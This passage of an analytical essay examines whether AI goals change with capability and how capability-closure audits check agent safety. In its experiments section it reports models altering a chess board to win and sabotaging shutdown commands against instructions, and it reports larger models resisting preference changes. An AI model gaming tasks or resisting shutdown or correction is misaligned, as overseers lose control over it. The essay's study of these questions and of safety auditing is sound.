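A defender of the theorems could accept this result, but then developers could deal with the threat by offering agents a Dreamland. A more natural reply is that an agent would probably value all the versions of counting sheep about equally, so we should not count them separately. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it abandons the way of counting that produced the prediction about shutdown, because we now need to know which differences the agent is likely to care about. I think this is his most damaging objection for anyone who wants to start from options alone, since dividing the future into options already involves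 a guess about goals.

Thorstad also objects to the premise that an agent could easily have had one of the rearranged goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. If he could also blackmail or murder her, a crime would be the best option under more of the possible rearrangements, but he would be hardly any more likely to commit one. He expects the same of a highly intelligent system that has learned its values from reasonably good training.

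Krakovna and Kramar's work is a partial reply, because in a sufficiently unfamiliar situation, training may not have ruled out the rearranged goals. Thorstad expects goals to generalise better as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of material. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. That is weak evidence, since a model's answer may differ from what it would do if it could act. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open that their values may predictably make them avoid seeking power.

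### Chess and shutdown experiments

Some experiments have looked directly for power-seeking in language models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on scheming by AI, describes one in which models played chess against a powerful program. They occasionally changed the board position in their own favour, especially after being told they could not win by normal play. In another experiment, models were told to shut themselves down while they were working through maths problems. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to.

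The non-profit Palisade Research published results from a shutdown experiment of this kind in May 2025. When the instructions told the models to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged it in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in seven and o4-mini in one. In a fuller report that September, Palisade found sabotage rates of up to 97%, depending on how the researchers worded the instruction and where they put it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

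Nobody had asked these models to resist shutdown, so the results give some support to Bostrom's idea that an agent may avoid it as a means to something else. But the researchers had given the models the goal of finishing the problems, and changing the instructions changed the models' behaviour while their options stayed the same. The experiments therefore do not show that someone who knew only the options could have predicted the result.

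A better test would give a model no goal and let it choose between a move that leads to one outcome and a move that leads to several. Researchers would vary the number of outcomes and shuffle their labels between runs. If the model chose the second move more often as the number of outcomes it led to grew, even when each outcome was unfamiliar, that would support the prediction. If its choices followed the labels instead, the content of the outcomes would matter more than their number.

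### Keeping or losing a tool

An agent's options predict its behaviour best when one option includes everything another offers and has no added drawbacks. Suppose the firm lets the payment assistant decide whether to keep its tool for editing the payee list. The assistant could keep the tool and never use it, so if it cares only about which payments it makes, it has no reason to sacrifice anything to get rid of the tool, whichever payments it prefers. This prediction could fail if the assistant objects to having the tool at all, perhaps because it has learned to avoid access it doesn't need.

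We can also infer little about the assistant's goal from the prediction. The copy that pays whoever emailed last has a use for the tool, but the copy that pays only suppliers might keep it too, since it has no reason not to. We learn only slightly more from the robot's choice. If it turns right, we can infer that the left outcome is not its favourite, but we can't tell which of the three exits it will take.

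Suppose the assistant can keep either the editing tool or its ability to read invoices, but not both. The editing tool lets it pay strangers and reading invoices lets it pay suppliers, so counting options makes the two choices equally likely. The firm could predict the choice only if it knew which copy of the assistant it had bought.

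## Whether goals change as capability grows

Suppose the firm has bought the copy of the payment assistant that pays only suppliers. Each year it replaces the language model inside with a more capable one but keeps the same tools and instructions. The added ability might leave the assistant's goals unchanged, make them more consistent, or shift them in a particular direction. A shift in a particular direction would give some support to the causal claim that abilities produce goals.

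Most of the theoretical debate concerns systems far more capable than today's, although researchers have begun to look for relevant evidence in language models.

### Any goal with any level of intelligence

Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

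Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version. He claims that highly intelligent agents, meaning those very able to achieve goals effectively in varied situations, could exist with more or less any goal, with two exceptions. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, since an agent that wanted to be less efficient would not stay efficient for long, and goals so complicated that the agent could hardly keep track of them.

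Anyone who denies this has to believe that there is some goal no efficient system could pursue. A society that spent a million years and vast resources trying to build such a system would have to fail, even if its survival depended on succeeding. Armstrong finds this very hard to believe.

He also asks us to imagine an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately predicts the results of any action. Someone could connect it to a system of ordinary human ability and give that system any goal they liked. The system would use the oracle to predict the result of each available action, then choose the one that best served its goal. The combination would be superintelligent and would have the chosen goal. High intelligence could be compatible with only a few goals only if the oracle were impossible to build or to use in this way.

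These are good arguments about what could exist, but the usual reply is that they don't establish what is likely. A carmaker can paint any car any colour, but if most sports car buyers ask for red, a car's speed is evidence about its colour. Armstrong's thesis is compatible with this reply. He doesn't try to show that goals vary freely as an agent becomes more intelligent, and says that for designers the thesis is mainly a warning not to rely on intelligence to produce good goals.

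In Eliezer Yudkowsky's stronger version of the orthogonality thesis, creating an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal itself. Two rival positions are mainly objections to this version.

### Values that shift with understanding

In 2024 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without fully determining them, a view she calls the obliqueness thesis. She rejects both the idea that values are independent of intelligence and the idea that all agents would end up with the same values if they became intelligent enough.

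One of Taylor's arguments concerns ontology, an agent's theory of what exists. We normally state a goal in terms of some ontology, and intelligent agents tend to replace theirs with better ones. For example, an early version of the payment assistant might treat a supplier as a name at the top of an invoice, while a later version understands that companies merge, sell their names and set up subsidiaries. If a supplier sells its name to one company and its factory to another, the old goal of paying that supplier doesn't settle which company to pay. The assistant has to extend the goal, and how it does so will depend partly on its new understanding. Taylor thinks nobody has found a satisfactory general method for translating goals from an old ontology into a new one.

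Another argument concerns the limits of reasoning. In the standard model, an ideal agent has consistent probabilities and maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood. No real agent can do all the calculations this requires in a complicated world, so an agent of low intelligence will tend to have values that fit the model badly.

Greater intelligence should make an agent's preferences more consistent, because inconsistent preferences can lose it money. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay €1 to swap a drink for one she prefers. A trader can swap her tea for juice, the juice for coffee and the coffee for tea, so she ends up with tea again after paying €3. If more intelligent agents notice and correct such inconsistencies, their values will change as their intelligence grows.

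An agent's beliefs depend on its intelligence. Taylor is sceptical that we can isolate a set of real values that don't, and that stay the same while the beliefs change, because the boundary between beliefs and values is unclear. Suppose we double the weight an agent gives to the possibility of rain, and halve the value it places on everything that could happen if it rains. It will make the same choices as before, so we can't tell from its behaviour which description is correct.

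This argument is weaker than the one about ontology. Two descriptions can fit the same choices even if only one of them matches how the agent works inside, and a designer who writes a goal into a program knows where the goal is. The argument about ontology would apply even to that designer, but it doesn't show how much the goals would change. For example, most people who learn that a table is mostly empty space still want a table. Taylor's rough guess is that values depend almost completely on intelligence, but she admits that it's unclear what question her guess answers.

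Wei Dai, who has long written about AI alignment, replied that the practical problem is the same. If very intelligent systems can still end up with different values, and we would be happy with only some of those values, their designers have as much reason as before to care which values a system gets.

### Selection for capability itself

The philosopher Nick Land thinks that selection turns resources, self-preservation and better thinking from useful means to many ends into ends in themselves. In his view, agents that care about increasing their own intelligence and power will tend to outcompete agents that care about anything else, so the more capable agents become, the more they will value capability itself.

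A 2026 restatement of his view agrees with Bostrom that a superintelligent system devoted to making paperclips could exist, and doesn't suggest that intelligent systems will be kind to people. But it objects to treating the paperclip maker as a likely result. As such a system's understanding of physics improved, it would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip. A rival whose only goal was to become more capable would be spared that effort. The restatement also gives the example of people, whose evolved drives to explore and gain status have broadened into building rockets and doing abstract mathematics.

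The main reply is that the paperclip maker could pursue capability as a means, spending a thousand years acquiring computers and doing research before making its paperclips. During those years it might behave almost the same as its rival, so selection could barely favour one over the other. For Land's defenders to be right, the small burden of remembering about paperclips would have to decide the competition. A system could also win early and then prevent any further competition, whatever its goal. The restatement accepts that this is possible and calls it the real crux, but answers that even an unchallenged ruler would need to keep thinking to repair itself and watch for threats.

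The result of selection also depends on what does the selecting. Fish that live in dark caves have often lost their sight, because evolution favours whatever helps an animal reproduce where it lives, and eyes take energy to maintain. Developers and customers currently select AI systems. If the payment assistant neglected invoices to study chess, the firm would replace it. Selection might favour the pursuit of capability if AI systems competed with one another without much human control, but competition would then explain those goals better than capability would.

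Land's view suggests that models should increasingly favour power and capability as they become more capable. Taylor's suggests that their values should change, and probably become more consistent, without all becoming the same. The orthogonality thesis is harder to test because it is a claim about what is possible, which no survey of existing models could refute. However, a strong link between capability and particular goals would make the possibility less interesting.

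### More consistent preferences

The best-known evidence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them, presenting each pair in both orders. They then tried to fit a utility function to each model's answers.

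Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some randomness in the choices. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that the researchers did not use to fit it, the more coherent they consider the model's preferences.

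Coherence rose with capability, measured mainly by scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the one with tea, coffee and juice, compared with 25% for random choices. More capable models also valued gambles closer to the average of their possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

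This fits Taylor's expectation that greater intelligence makes preferences more consistent. However, a program that always chose the alphabetically first outcome and one that always chose the last would be equally coherent, since neither would have cyclic preferences, yet they would rank outcomes in opposite orders. So even if capability and coherence were perfectly correlated, we could not infer from this which goals a capable system has.

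Mazeika and colleagues also looked at what the models preferred and found that more capable models tended to have more similar preferences. They suspect that this is mainly because the models learned from much of the same text, though it could also suggest that intelligence leads to particular values. But intelligence would be a strange explanation for some of the shared preferences. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

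The results on power give Land little support. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI system and compared the scores with the models' utilities. More capable models were generally more opposed to gaining power by coercion. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without coercion, but this tendency did not change with capability.

A result about changing values fits Bostrom's view better. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes would be reversed, and larger models were more averse to losing their stronger preferences. Bostrom lists preserving one's goals among the means that are useful for many different goals, so this could be an early sign of convergence on such means. It could also come from human writing, in which people often dislike having their values changed by someone else.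 Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

### Preferences that fail to motivate

A language model's answer to a hypothetical question, like a person's, may be a poor guide to what it would do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models would work harder for the outcomes they said they preferred.

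Zhou and Ackerman used seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The models chose between outcomes involving religions, animal species, countries and policies, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. The researchers then told each model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won. The outcome was among the model's favourites in one version and near the bottom of its ranking in the other. The tasks were to write an essay, a grant abstract or a report on a technical incident, or to translate from Chinese. Three other language models judged the results without knowing which outcome was at stake.

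If the preferences had motivated the models, the work done for a favoured outcome should have been better. That work won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance, and it was not reliably better in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. But the models could do better work when the prompt urged them to make a strong effort. That work won 77% of comparisons with work done without the encouragement, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations.

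This is a serious problem for reading the fitted utilities as goals. A goal organises behaviour, and these rankings seem to organise little beyond answers to questions about preferences. Which painting to save is also a question about preferences, so the result on open questions adds little support for that reading.

Still, a conscientious translator works equally hard for clients she likes and clients she doesn't, and developers train assistants to do much the same. Another of Zhou and Ackerman's tests suggests that an outcome can affect a model's work if it is bad enough. When success would fund something plainly harmful, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for which no outcome was at stake, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. But the researchers had chosen causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so training is a more likely explanation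 for the effect than capability.

Measured coherence also depends on the method. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which examines models' choices between real tasks, cites other recent work that found only moderate coherence in revealed preferences and large differences between models' reported values and their behaviour. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to put numbers on the preferences of a person described to them. Someone who would pay €50 for a lamp and €30 for a chair, for example, should need €20 to accept the chair in exchange for the lamp. The models' answers were so inconsistent in this way that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. These judgements were about someone else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about the models' own, but they show that a model can rank outcomes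 coherently and still be inconsistent about amounts.

### Errors that follow no pattern

Greater capability might also change how systems fail. A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal should keep making the same kind of mistake, while one without a stable goal might fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by asking models the same question repeatedly, usually at least 30 times. They split the error into bias, which is the error of the average answer, and variance, which is how much the answers differ from one another:

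error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the payment assistant handles the same €100 invoice many times. With squared errors, its possible failures would score as follows.

| What the assistant pays | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €110 every time | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| €90 half the time, €110 half the time | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
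| €100 half the time, €120 half the time | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still more incoherent, although about as accurate as the shorter ones.

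Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. They interpret this to mean that networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

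They conclude that advanced systems doing complex work will probably fail in inconsistent ways that don't reflect any stable goal. This counts against the idea that capability alone makes a system pursue anything single-mindedly, including more capability. It also complicates Taylor's argument that intelligence makes agents more consistent. It does not contradict the findings of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make erratic mistakes when carrying out tasks.

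The conclusion is less striking than it sounds, because error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while a system becomes more reliable. If an upgrade cuts squared bias from 60 to 10 and variance from 40 to 20, error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67% even though variance has halved.

Variance also doesn't show that a system lacks a goal. A darts player whose throws scatter widely but evenly around the bullseye has high variance and almost no bias, and she is clearly aiming at it. Conversely, a model that always gives the wrong date for a battle has a bias, but it probably isn't trying to mislead people. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with correct answers, and they believe the models' training had not rewarded the wrong thing in any important way. They warn that where training does reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could become the main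 kind of error as models improve.

### How fully models use their abilities

A system may also fail because it doesn't make full use of what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities should have allowed. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result given its abilities − random result).

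Each result is an average over many attempts. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was imprecise. In a separate test, the researchers measured how accurately the model could estimate a block's height, and used this to simulate how tall a tower it should have been able to build. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's abilities should allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm, the model scores 0.75. A model with poor abilities can score 1 if it makes full use of them.

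The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No model clearly made full use of its abilities when it had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once before moving on. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't eliminate the shortfall.

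Goal-directedness scores were not closely related to ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but when it also had to plan the tower, it did no better than the other models, so it scored lower for goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that how fully a model uses its abilities is a fairly stable trait, distinct from the abilities themselves.

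The result resembles the orthogonality thesis, since having an ability did not guarantee a tendency to use it. But the researchers had set the goal, so the experiment shows nothing about which goals a more capable model would have by itself. A model that stopped measuring early may also have been following another tendency learned in training, such as keeping answers short. All the tasks involved stacking blocks, and Everitt and colleagues left reasoning models out of the main comparison because these often invented the environment's replies. Models trained since then to complete long tasks might well do better.

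### Looking inside a model

A poor result can also come from a mistaken belief. If the payment assistant sends money to an old account, it may be trying to pay the supplier but have the wrong details. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to distinguish such mistakes from a lack of goal-directedness by both testing a model's behaviour and examining its internal activity.

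In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to find its way to a goal square on grids between 7 and 15 squares wide. It made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not just favouring certain directions.

They then trained a small network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstructed maps got about 70% of squares right and showed roughly where the model and the goal were. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58% would have been right on the reconstructed map. This suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using a faulty map. Some of the agreement must be luck, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is right.

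The reconstruction gives Taylor's view modest support. The map included the goal square but located it less precisely on larger grids. So when this model's picture of the world was unclear, its picture of the goal was unclear too. This does not show that the model would adopt a different goal if its picture improved.

In some grids the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed the key, it collected the key 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its tendency to go for the key came from its training, not from its instructions or its ability to reach the key.

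The experiment involved a single model, so it can't show how goals vary with capability. Changing the model's internal activity at a single layer also had no effect on its behaviour, and only much broader changes did. The maps may therefore reflect information that the model holds without showing how it uses that information to choose a move.

### Separating ability from training

When researchers compare a more capable model with a less capable one, the two usually differ in training too. The more capable model may have been trained on more text, or on more examples of following instructions. Any difference in their preferences could come from this training rather than from capability. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarities they found between models' preferences also come from training.

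A cleaner test would make one model more capable without training it further, for example by giving it more time to think. Hägele and colleagues did something like this by raising the limit on how much their models could reason. Accuracy improved, and every model except Sonnet 4 gave slightly more consistent answers, as measured by error-incoherence. (Incoherence was higher in attempts where a model happened to reason longer under the same limit.) But the questions had fixed answers, and the models could not choose between goals. To find out whether extra ability changes what a model pursues, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with choices between outcomes, and with real consequences for the model's later options.

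## Auditing what a system can reach

If a system's closure rules out the harm in question, an auditor does not need to know how the system's goals change with capability. Spera turns this into a method for checking whether systems are safe.

The auditor first chooses a forbidden set F of outcomes that the system must never be able to bring about. A configuration A is the set of capabilities a system starts with. Spera calls it safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden, or cl(A) ∩ F = ∅. If the only forbidden outcome is paying strangers, an assistant's safety depends on whether it can pay them, not on whether it wants to.

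A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe configuration that would become safe if it lost any one of its members. Suppose paying a stranger is the only forbidden outcome. The abilities to edit the payee list and to send payments form a minimal unsafe set, since together they make the payment possible and neither does so alone. If we add the ability to read invoices, the configuration is still unsafe but no longer minimal. A single forbidden capability is also a minimal unsafe set.

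A configuration is unsafe exactly when it contains a minimal unsafe set. If it is unsafe, we can keep removing capabilities it doesn't need to reach the forbidden outcome until only a minimal unsafe set remains. Conversely, adding capabilities to a minimal unsafe set never makes it safe, because in this model a system doesn't lose one capability by gaining another.

### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

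Spera's central theorem is that two safe agents can form an unsafe system. The proof uses only three capabilities (u₁, u₂ and f) and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together yield f. Suppose f is forbidden. An agent with only u₁ has the closure {u₁}, and an agent with only u₂ has the closure {u₂}, so both are safe. Together they have the closure {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe because it contains f.

A firm could run into this problem if it split its payment assistant into two agents, one that edits the payee list and one that sends payments. An auditor who examined each agent separately would correctly conclude that neither can pay a stranger on its own, but would miss that the two can do so together.

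If every rule has a single precondition, two agents can't reach anything together that neither could reach alone. Suppose they can reach f together, and we trace f back to its origin. Each rule along the way has only one precondition, so the trail never branches and ends at one starting capability. Whichever agent holds that capability could have reached f alone. In symbols, cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B). With joint preconditions, the trail can branch and end at capabilities held by different agents.

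Checking every pair of agents is not enough either. If f requires three capabilities and three agents hold one each, the three together can reach f even though no pair can. The same problem arises at any group size, because a rule can have one more precondition than the number of agents the auditor checks together.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new, and that security researchers have studied privilege escalation through combined capabilities for decades. He says that applying the mathematics to AI agents is new. Some independent evidence suggests that the problem matters for these agents. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) cites a study of 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them. The researchers used fuzzing, running programs on large numbers of generated inputs to make them fail. Of the 365 vulnerabilities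 they confirmed, 302 (83%) required more than one tool.

Forbidding the dangerous combination can also block legitimate work. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary outside the company. The agent passes the permission check for each tool. An auditor using closures could prevent the leak by removing either the reading tool or the sending tool, but the agent may need both for other tasks.

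ChainCaps instead attaches a list of permitted destinations to each piece of data. When the agent combines two pieces, the result may go only where both were allowed to go. If a confidential report may go to the legal and finance departments, and a public article may go anywhere, a summary of the two may go only to legal and finance. The agent can still email the article to a customer. The method works only if the permissions are correct and the monitoring software can detect how the data moves, and Jiang and colleagues limit their claims to those conditions.

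### How common joint dependencies are

Spera reports a joint dependency in 42.6% of agent runs overall, but the rate was 47.4% in ToolBench G3 (237 of 500 runs) and 36.5% in TaskBench (146 of 400). The 95% confidence interval for the combined rate, 39.4% to 45.8%, covers only sampling error, and there is more doubt about how Spera identified the dependencies.

TaskBench comes with a graph of how its tools depend on one another. For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies from the runs. Two people also labelled 50 of those runs by hand and mostly agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This figure does not measure how often the program agreed with them.

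The same team processed both datasets with the same software. The paper says at one point that it validates its hypotheses on four datasets, but its results table marks two of them, AgentBench and Gorilla, as pending. In *Capability Safety as Datalog*, Spera describes the 900 runs as sessions in a telephone company's customer-service system. They are the same public benchmark runs, so they add no evidence about telephone companies.

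A joint dependency can also be harmless. In the Paris example, booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check, and there is no reason to forbid it. The data suggest that auditors should expect rules with several preconditions, but they don't measure how many of those rules lead to harm.

### A telecom audit with the wrong answer

Spera's worked example of a safety audit is the telephone company in *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure*. The March 2026 paper gives the system 12 capabilities and six rules:

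| Preconditions | What they yield |
|---|---|
| Classify the customer's intent (c1) | Read billing history (c3), query the service catalogue (c7) |
| Classify intent (c1), look up the customer (c2) | Read payment details (c10) |
| Read billing history (c3), check credit eligibility (c5) | Apply a credit (c6) |
| Query the catalogue (c7), check service eligibility (c8) | Add or upgrade a service (c9) |
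| Look up the customer (c2) | Log a dispute (c4), check credit eligibility (c5), check service eligibility (c8) |
| Read billing history (c3), read payment details (c10) | Export account data in bulk (c12) |

Bulk export is forbidden. So is c11, changing a payment method or amount, which no rule yields.

The paper considers a billing agent that starts with c1 to c5, a service agent that starts with c1, c2, c7 and c8, and a payment agent that starts with c1, c2 and c10. According to the paper, each is safe alone, but the billing and payment agents are unsafe together because they combine c3 with c10.

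However, each of the three agents is unsafe on its own under the paper's rules. Each starts with c1 (classifying intent) and c2 (looking up the customer). c1 yields billing history, and c1 and c2 together yield payment details. Billing history and payment details then yield bulk export. Applying the remaining rules gives all three agents the same closure, which contains every capability except c11.

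The paper gives the billing agent's closure as c1 to c6 in one place and c1 to c9 in another, and both versions omit payment details. Its step-by-step account of a customer session does list both c3 and c10 in the closure of {c1, c2}, but still labels the configuration safe.

The paper's list of minimal unsafe sets is also incomplete. It contains {c11} and {c3, c10}. To find the others, we can work backwards from bulk export. An agent can have billing history from the start or get it from c1. It can have payment details from the start or get them from c1 and c2. This gives {c3, c10}, {c1, c10} and {c1, c2}. (Starting with c3, c1 and c2 also works, but it isn't minimal, because c1 already yields c3.) The two forbidden capabilities by themselves complete the list:

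{c11}, {c12}, {c3, c10}, {c1, c10}, {c1, c2}.

The paper proposes comparing the capabilities each session starts with against its list of two sets. All three agents would pass this check. Even an agent that started with bulk export would pass, because {c12} is not on the list.

The rules illustrate Spera's theorem, though with different agents. An agent that can only classify intent is safe, and so is one that can only look up customers, but together they can export the company's data.

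A useful customer-service system would almost certainly have to understand requests and look up customers, so the company has a serious problem if the rules are right. But the last rule looks wrong, because reading one customer's bills and payment details would not normally let an agent export everyone's. An export would probably also require a tool that can query many accounts at once. If we added that tool as a third precondition, the three agents would be safe as long as none of them could get it. An auditor would have to ask the company which version of the rule is correct.

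The example shows why it is better to run the closure algorithm than to rely on a written statement that a system is safe. A derivation certificate can prove that an agent can reach bulk export, and here it needs only three rules. But a claim of safety means that no derivation exists, and a reader can't confirm this from a list of rules that someone chose to apply. Recomputing the closure tests this by checking every rule, which takes about 24 operations for the telephone company.

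### Whether to list the minimal unsafe sets

Spera recommends computing the minimal unsafe sets in advance so that a system can check new combinations of agents quickly. He claims that deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete. If he is right, there is probably no fast method that works in every case.

In fact, the definition provides a fast method. An auditor computes the closure of the set to check that it contains something forbidden, then computes the closure of the set without each member in turn to check that it is safe. For a set of five capabilities, this takes six closures. The problem could therefore be coNP-complete only if P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

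Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can still be impractical because there may be too many. Suppose a forbidden outcome requires 20 capabilities, and a system can get each of the 20 from either of two others. For each of the 20, a minimal unsafe set can contain the capability itself or either of its two sources. That makes 3²⁰ sets, or about 3.5 billion, from only 61 capabilities and 41 rules.

An auditor can decide whether a particular configuration is safe by computing one closure, without using this list. In this example, the closure takes at most 61 queue entries and 60 subtractions. A precomputed list might save time in a large system that has to check many combinations, if the list is short and someone has verified it.

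### Gaps in the audit surface

Auditors may also want to know what a system could do after its next few upgrades. For this purpose, Spera defines a "safe audit surface". It contains:

- the emergent capabilities that are not forbidden
- the members of the near-miss frontier that the system could safely acquire
- the capabilities with the largest safe closure gains, up to some chosen number k.

He claims that the surface is complete, meaning every capability the system can safely acquire is either on it or reachable from something on it. The proof explicitly includes capabilities the system already has the means to reach.

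The Paris assistant is a counterexample, because the surface omits its ability to check visas, along with flight and hotel search. Visa checking follows from parsing the request alone, so it isn't emergent, and none of the seven emergent capabilities leads back to it. It also isn't on the frontier or among the possible gains, because the assistant can already reach it. This is easy to fix by reporting the whole closure.

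A rule with two missing preconditions poses a harder problem. Neither precondition is then on the near-miss frontier, as with the bank login and the signing key, and this contradicts the lemma that Spera's completeness proof depends on. He argues for the lemma that a new capability enlarges the closure, so some rule must have been missing only that capability. But adding the login would enlarge the closure by one even if no rule fired, because the closure would now contain the login.

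The list of the k largest gains may include the login or the key, depending on k. If k is 2, the list will contain only the currency converter and the calendar.

Suppose the system could empty the firm's account with the login and the key together, but not with either alone. One team asks for the login and another asks for the key. An auditor who checks each request against the current system will find each one safe, but granting both is unsafe. The auditor needs to check all pending requests together, or approve one and recompute what the system can reach before considering the other.

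It would also help to know how many new capabilities separate a system from each forbidden outcome. Spera defines this "acquisition distance" as the smallest number of capabilities one would have to add to make the outcome reachable. But his definition allows the outcome itself to be one of the additions, so the distance is never more than 1. A useful version would count only capabilities someone can actually install, such as a login or a key, and exclude outcomes such as "empty the account".

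### What the Datalog translation adds

Because Spera's framework is equivalent to propositional Datalog, auditors can use methods from database research. One is provenance, which records the starting facts that a conclusion depends on. Spera shows that the minimal unsafe sets are the smallest sets of starting facts from which the program derives the conclusion "forbidden".

Provenance would have helped the telephone company. In the paper's account of a session, the safety check stops the payment agent from joining, and the system then removes the agent's access to payment details (c10). But the agent can reach bulk export from either {c1, c10} or {c1, c2}, so removing c10 leaves the second route open. Removing c1 from the agent eliminates both routes, though other agents in the session may still supply c1.

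If a firm changes one rule, a database algorithm called DRed (delete and rederive) can recompute only the conclusions that depend on it. This could save a lot of work when ranking possible acquisitions by closure gain, because each candidate needs its own closure. It would save less when checking the safety of one configuration, which takes only one closure.

The translation also shows that an auditor can't represent a safeguard as one more capability, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion in this fragment of Datalog. Giving the payment assistant a fraud monitor would leave "pay a stranger" in its closure. The auditor has to change the rules instead, for example by making a manager's approval a precondition for paying anyone new. The assistant is then safe unless it can get the approval, which might require only a convincing email to the manager.

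### Capabilities and rules that nobody listed

A closure can show that a system is safe only if the lists of capabilities and rules are complete, which is the method's most serious limit. Even the telephone company's six rules are wrong or incomplete in at least one place.

Firms could try to learn the rules from records of their agents' actions. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* recommends starting with 90 days of session logs, but warns that rare combinations, which are the most likely to be dangerous, may need targeted tests. It also relies on a theorem about how many records are enough. The abstract of *Safety is Non-Compositional* claims such a result, but the section on future research describes the question as open.

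In *Safety as Computation*, Spera gives a bound on the probability that his method keeps a false rule. For a rule extracted from n observed cases, this probability is at most e^(−0.045n), or about 1% with 100 cases. But an auditor who wants to rule out harm should worry more about missing rules than false ones. If two capabilities have never appeared together in the logs, the method has no cases from which to learn what they do together.

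Experiments can fill some of these gaps. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) describes a method for finding out what an agent can do by giving it instructions and watching the results. In one example, a café robot can pick up items, put them down and move between tables. To pick up a can, the robot must be at the right table, its battery must have charge and its arm must be empty. The attempt then succeeds with probability 0.7, drains the battery with probability 0.2 and otherwise changes nothing.

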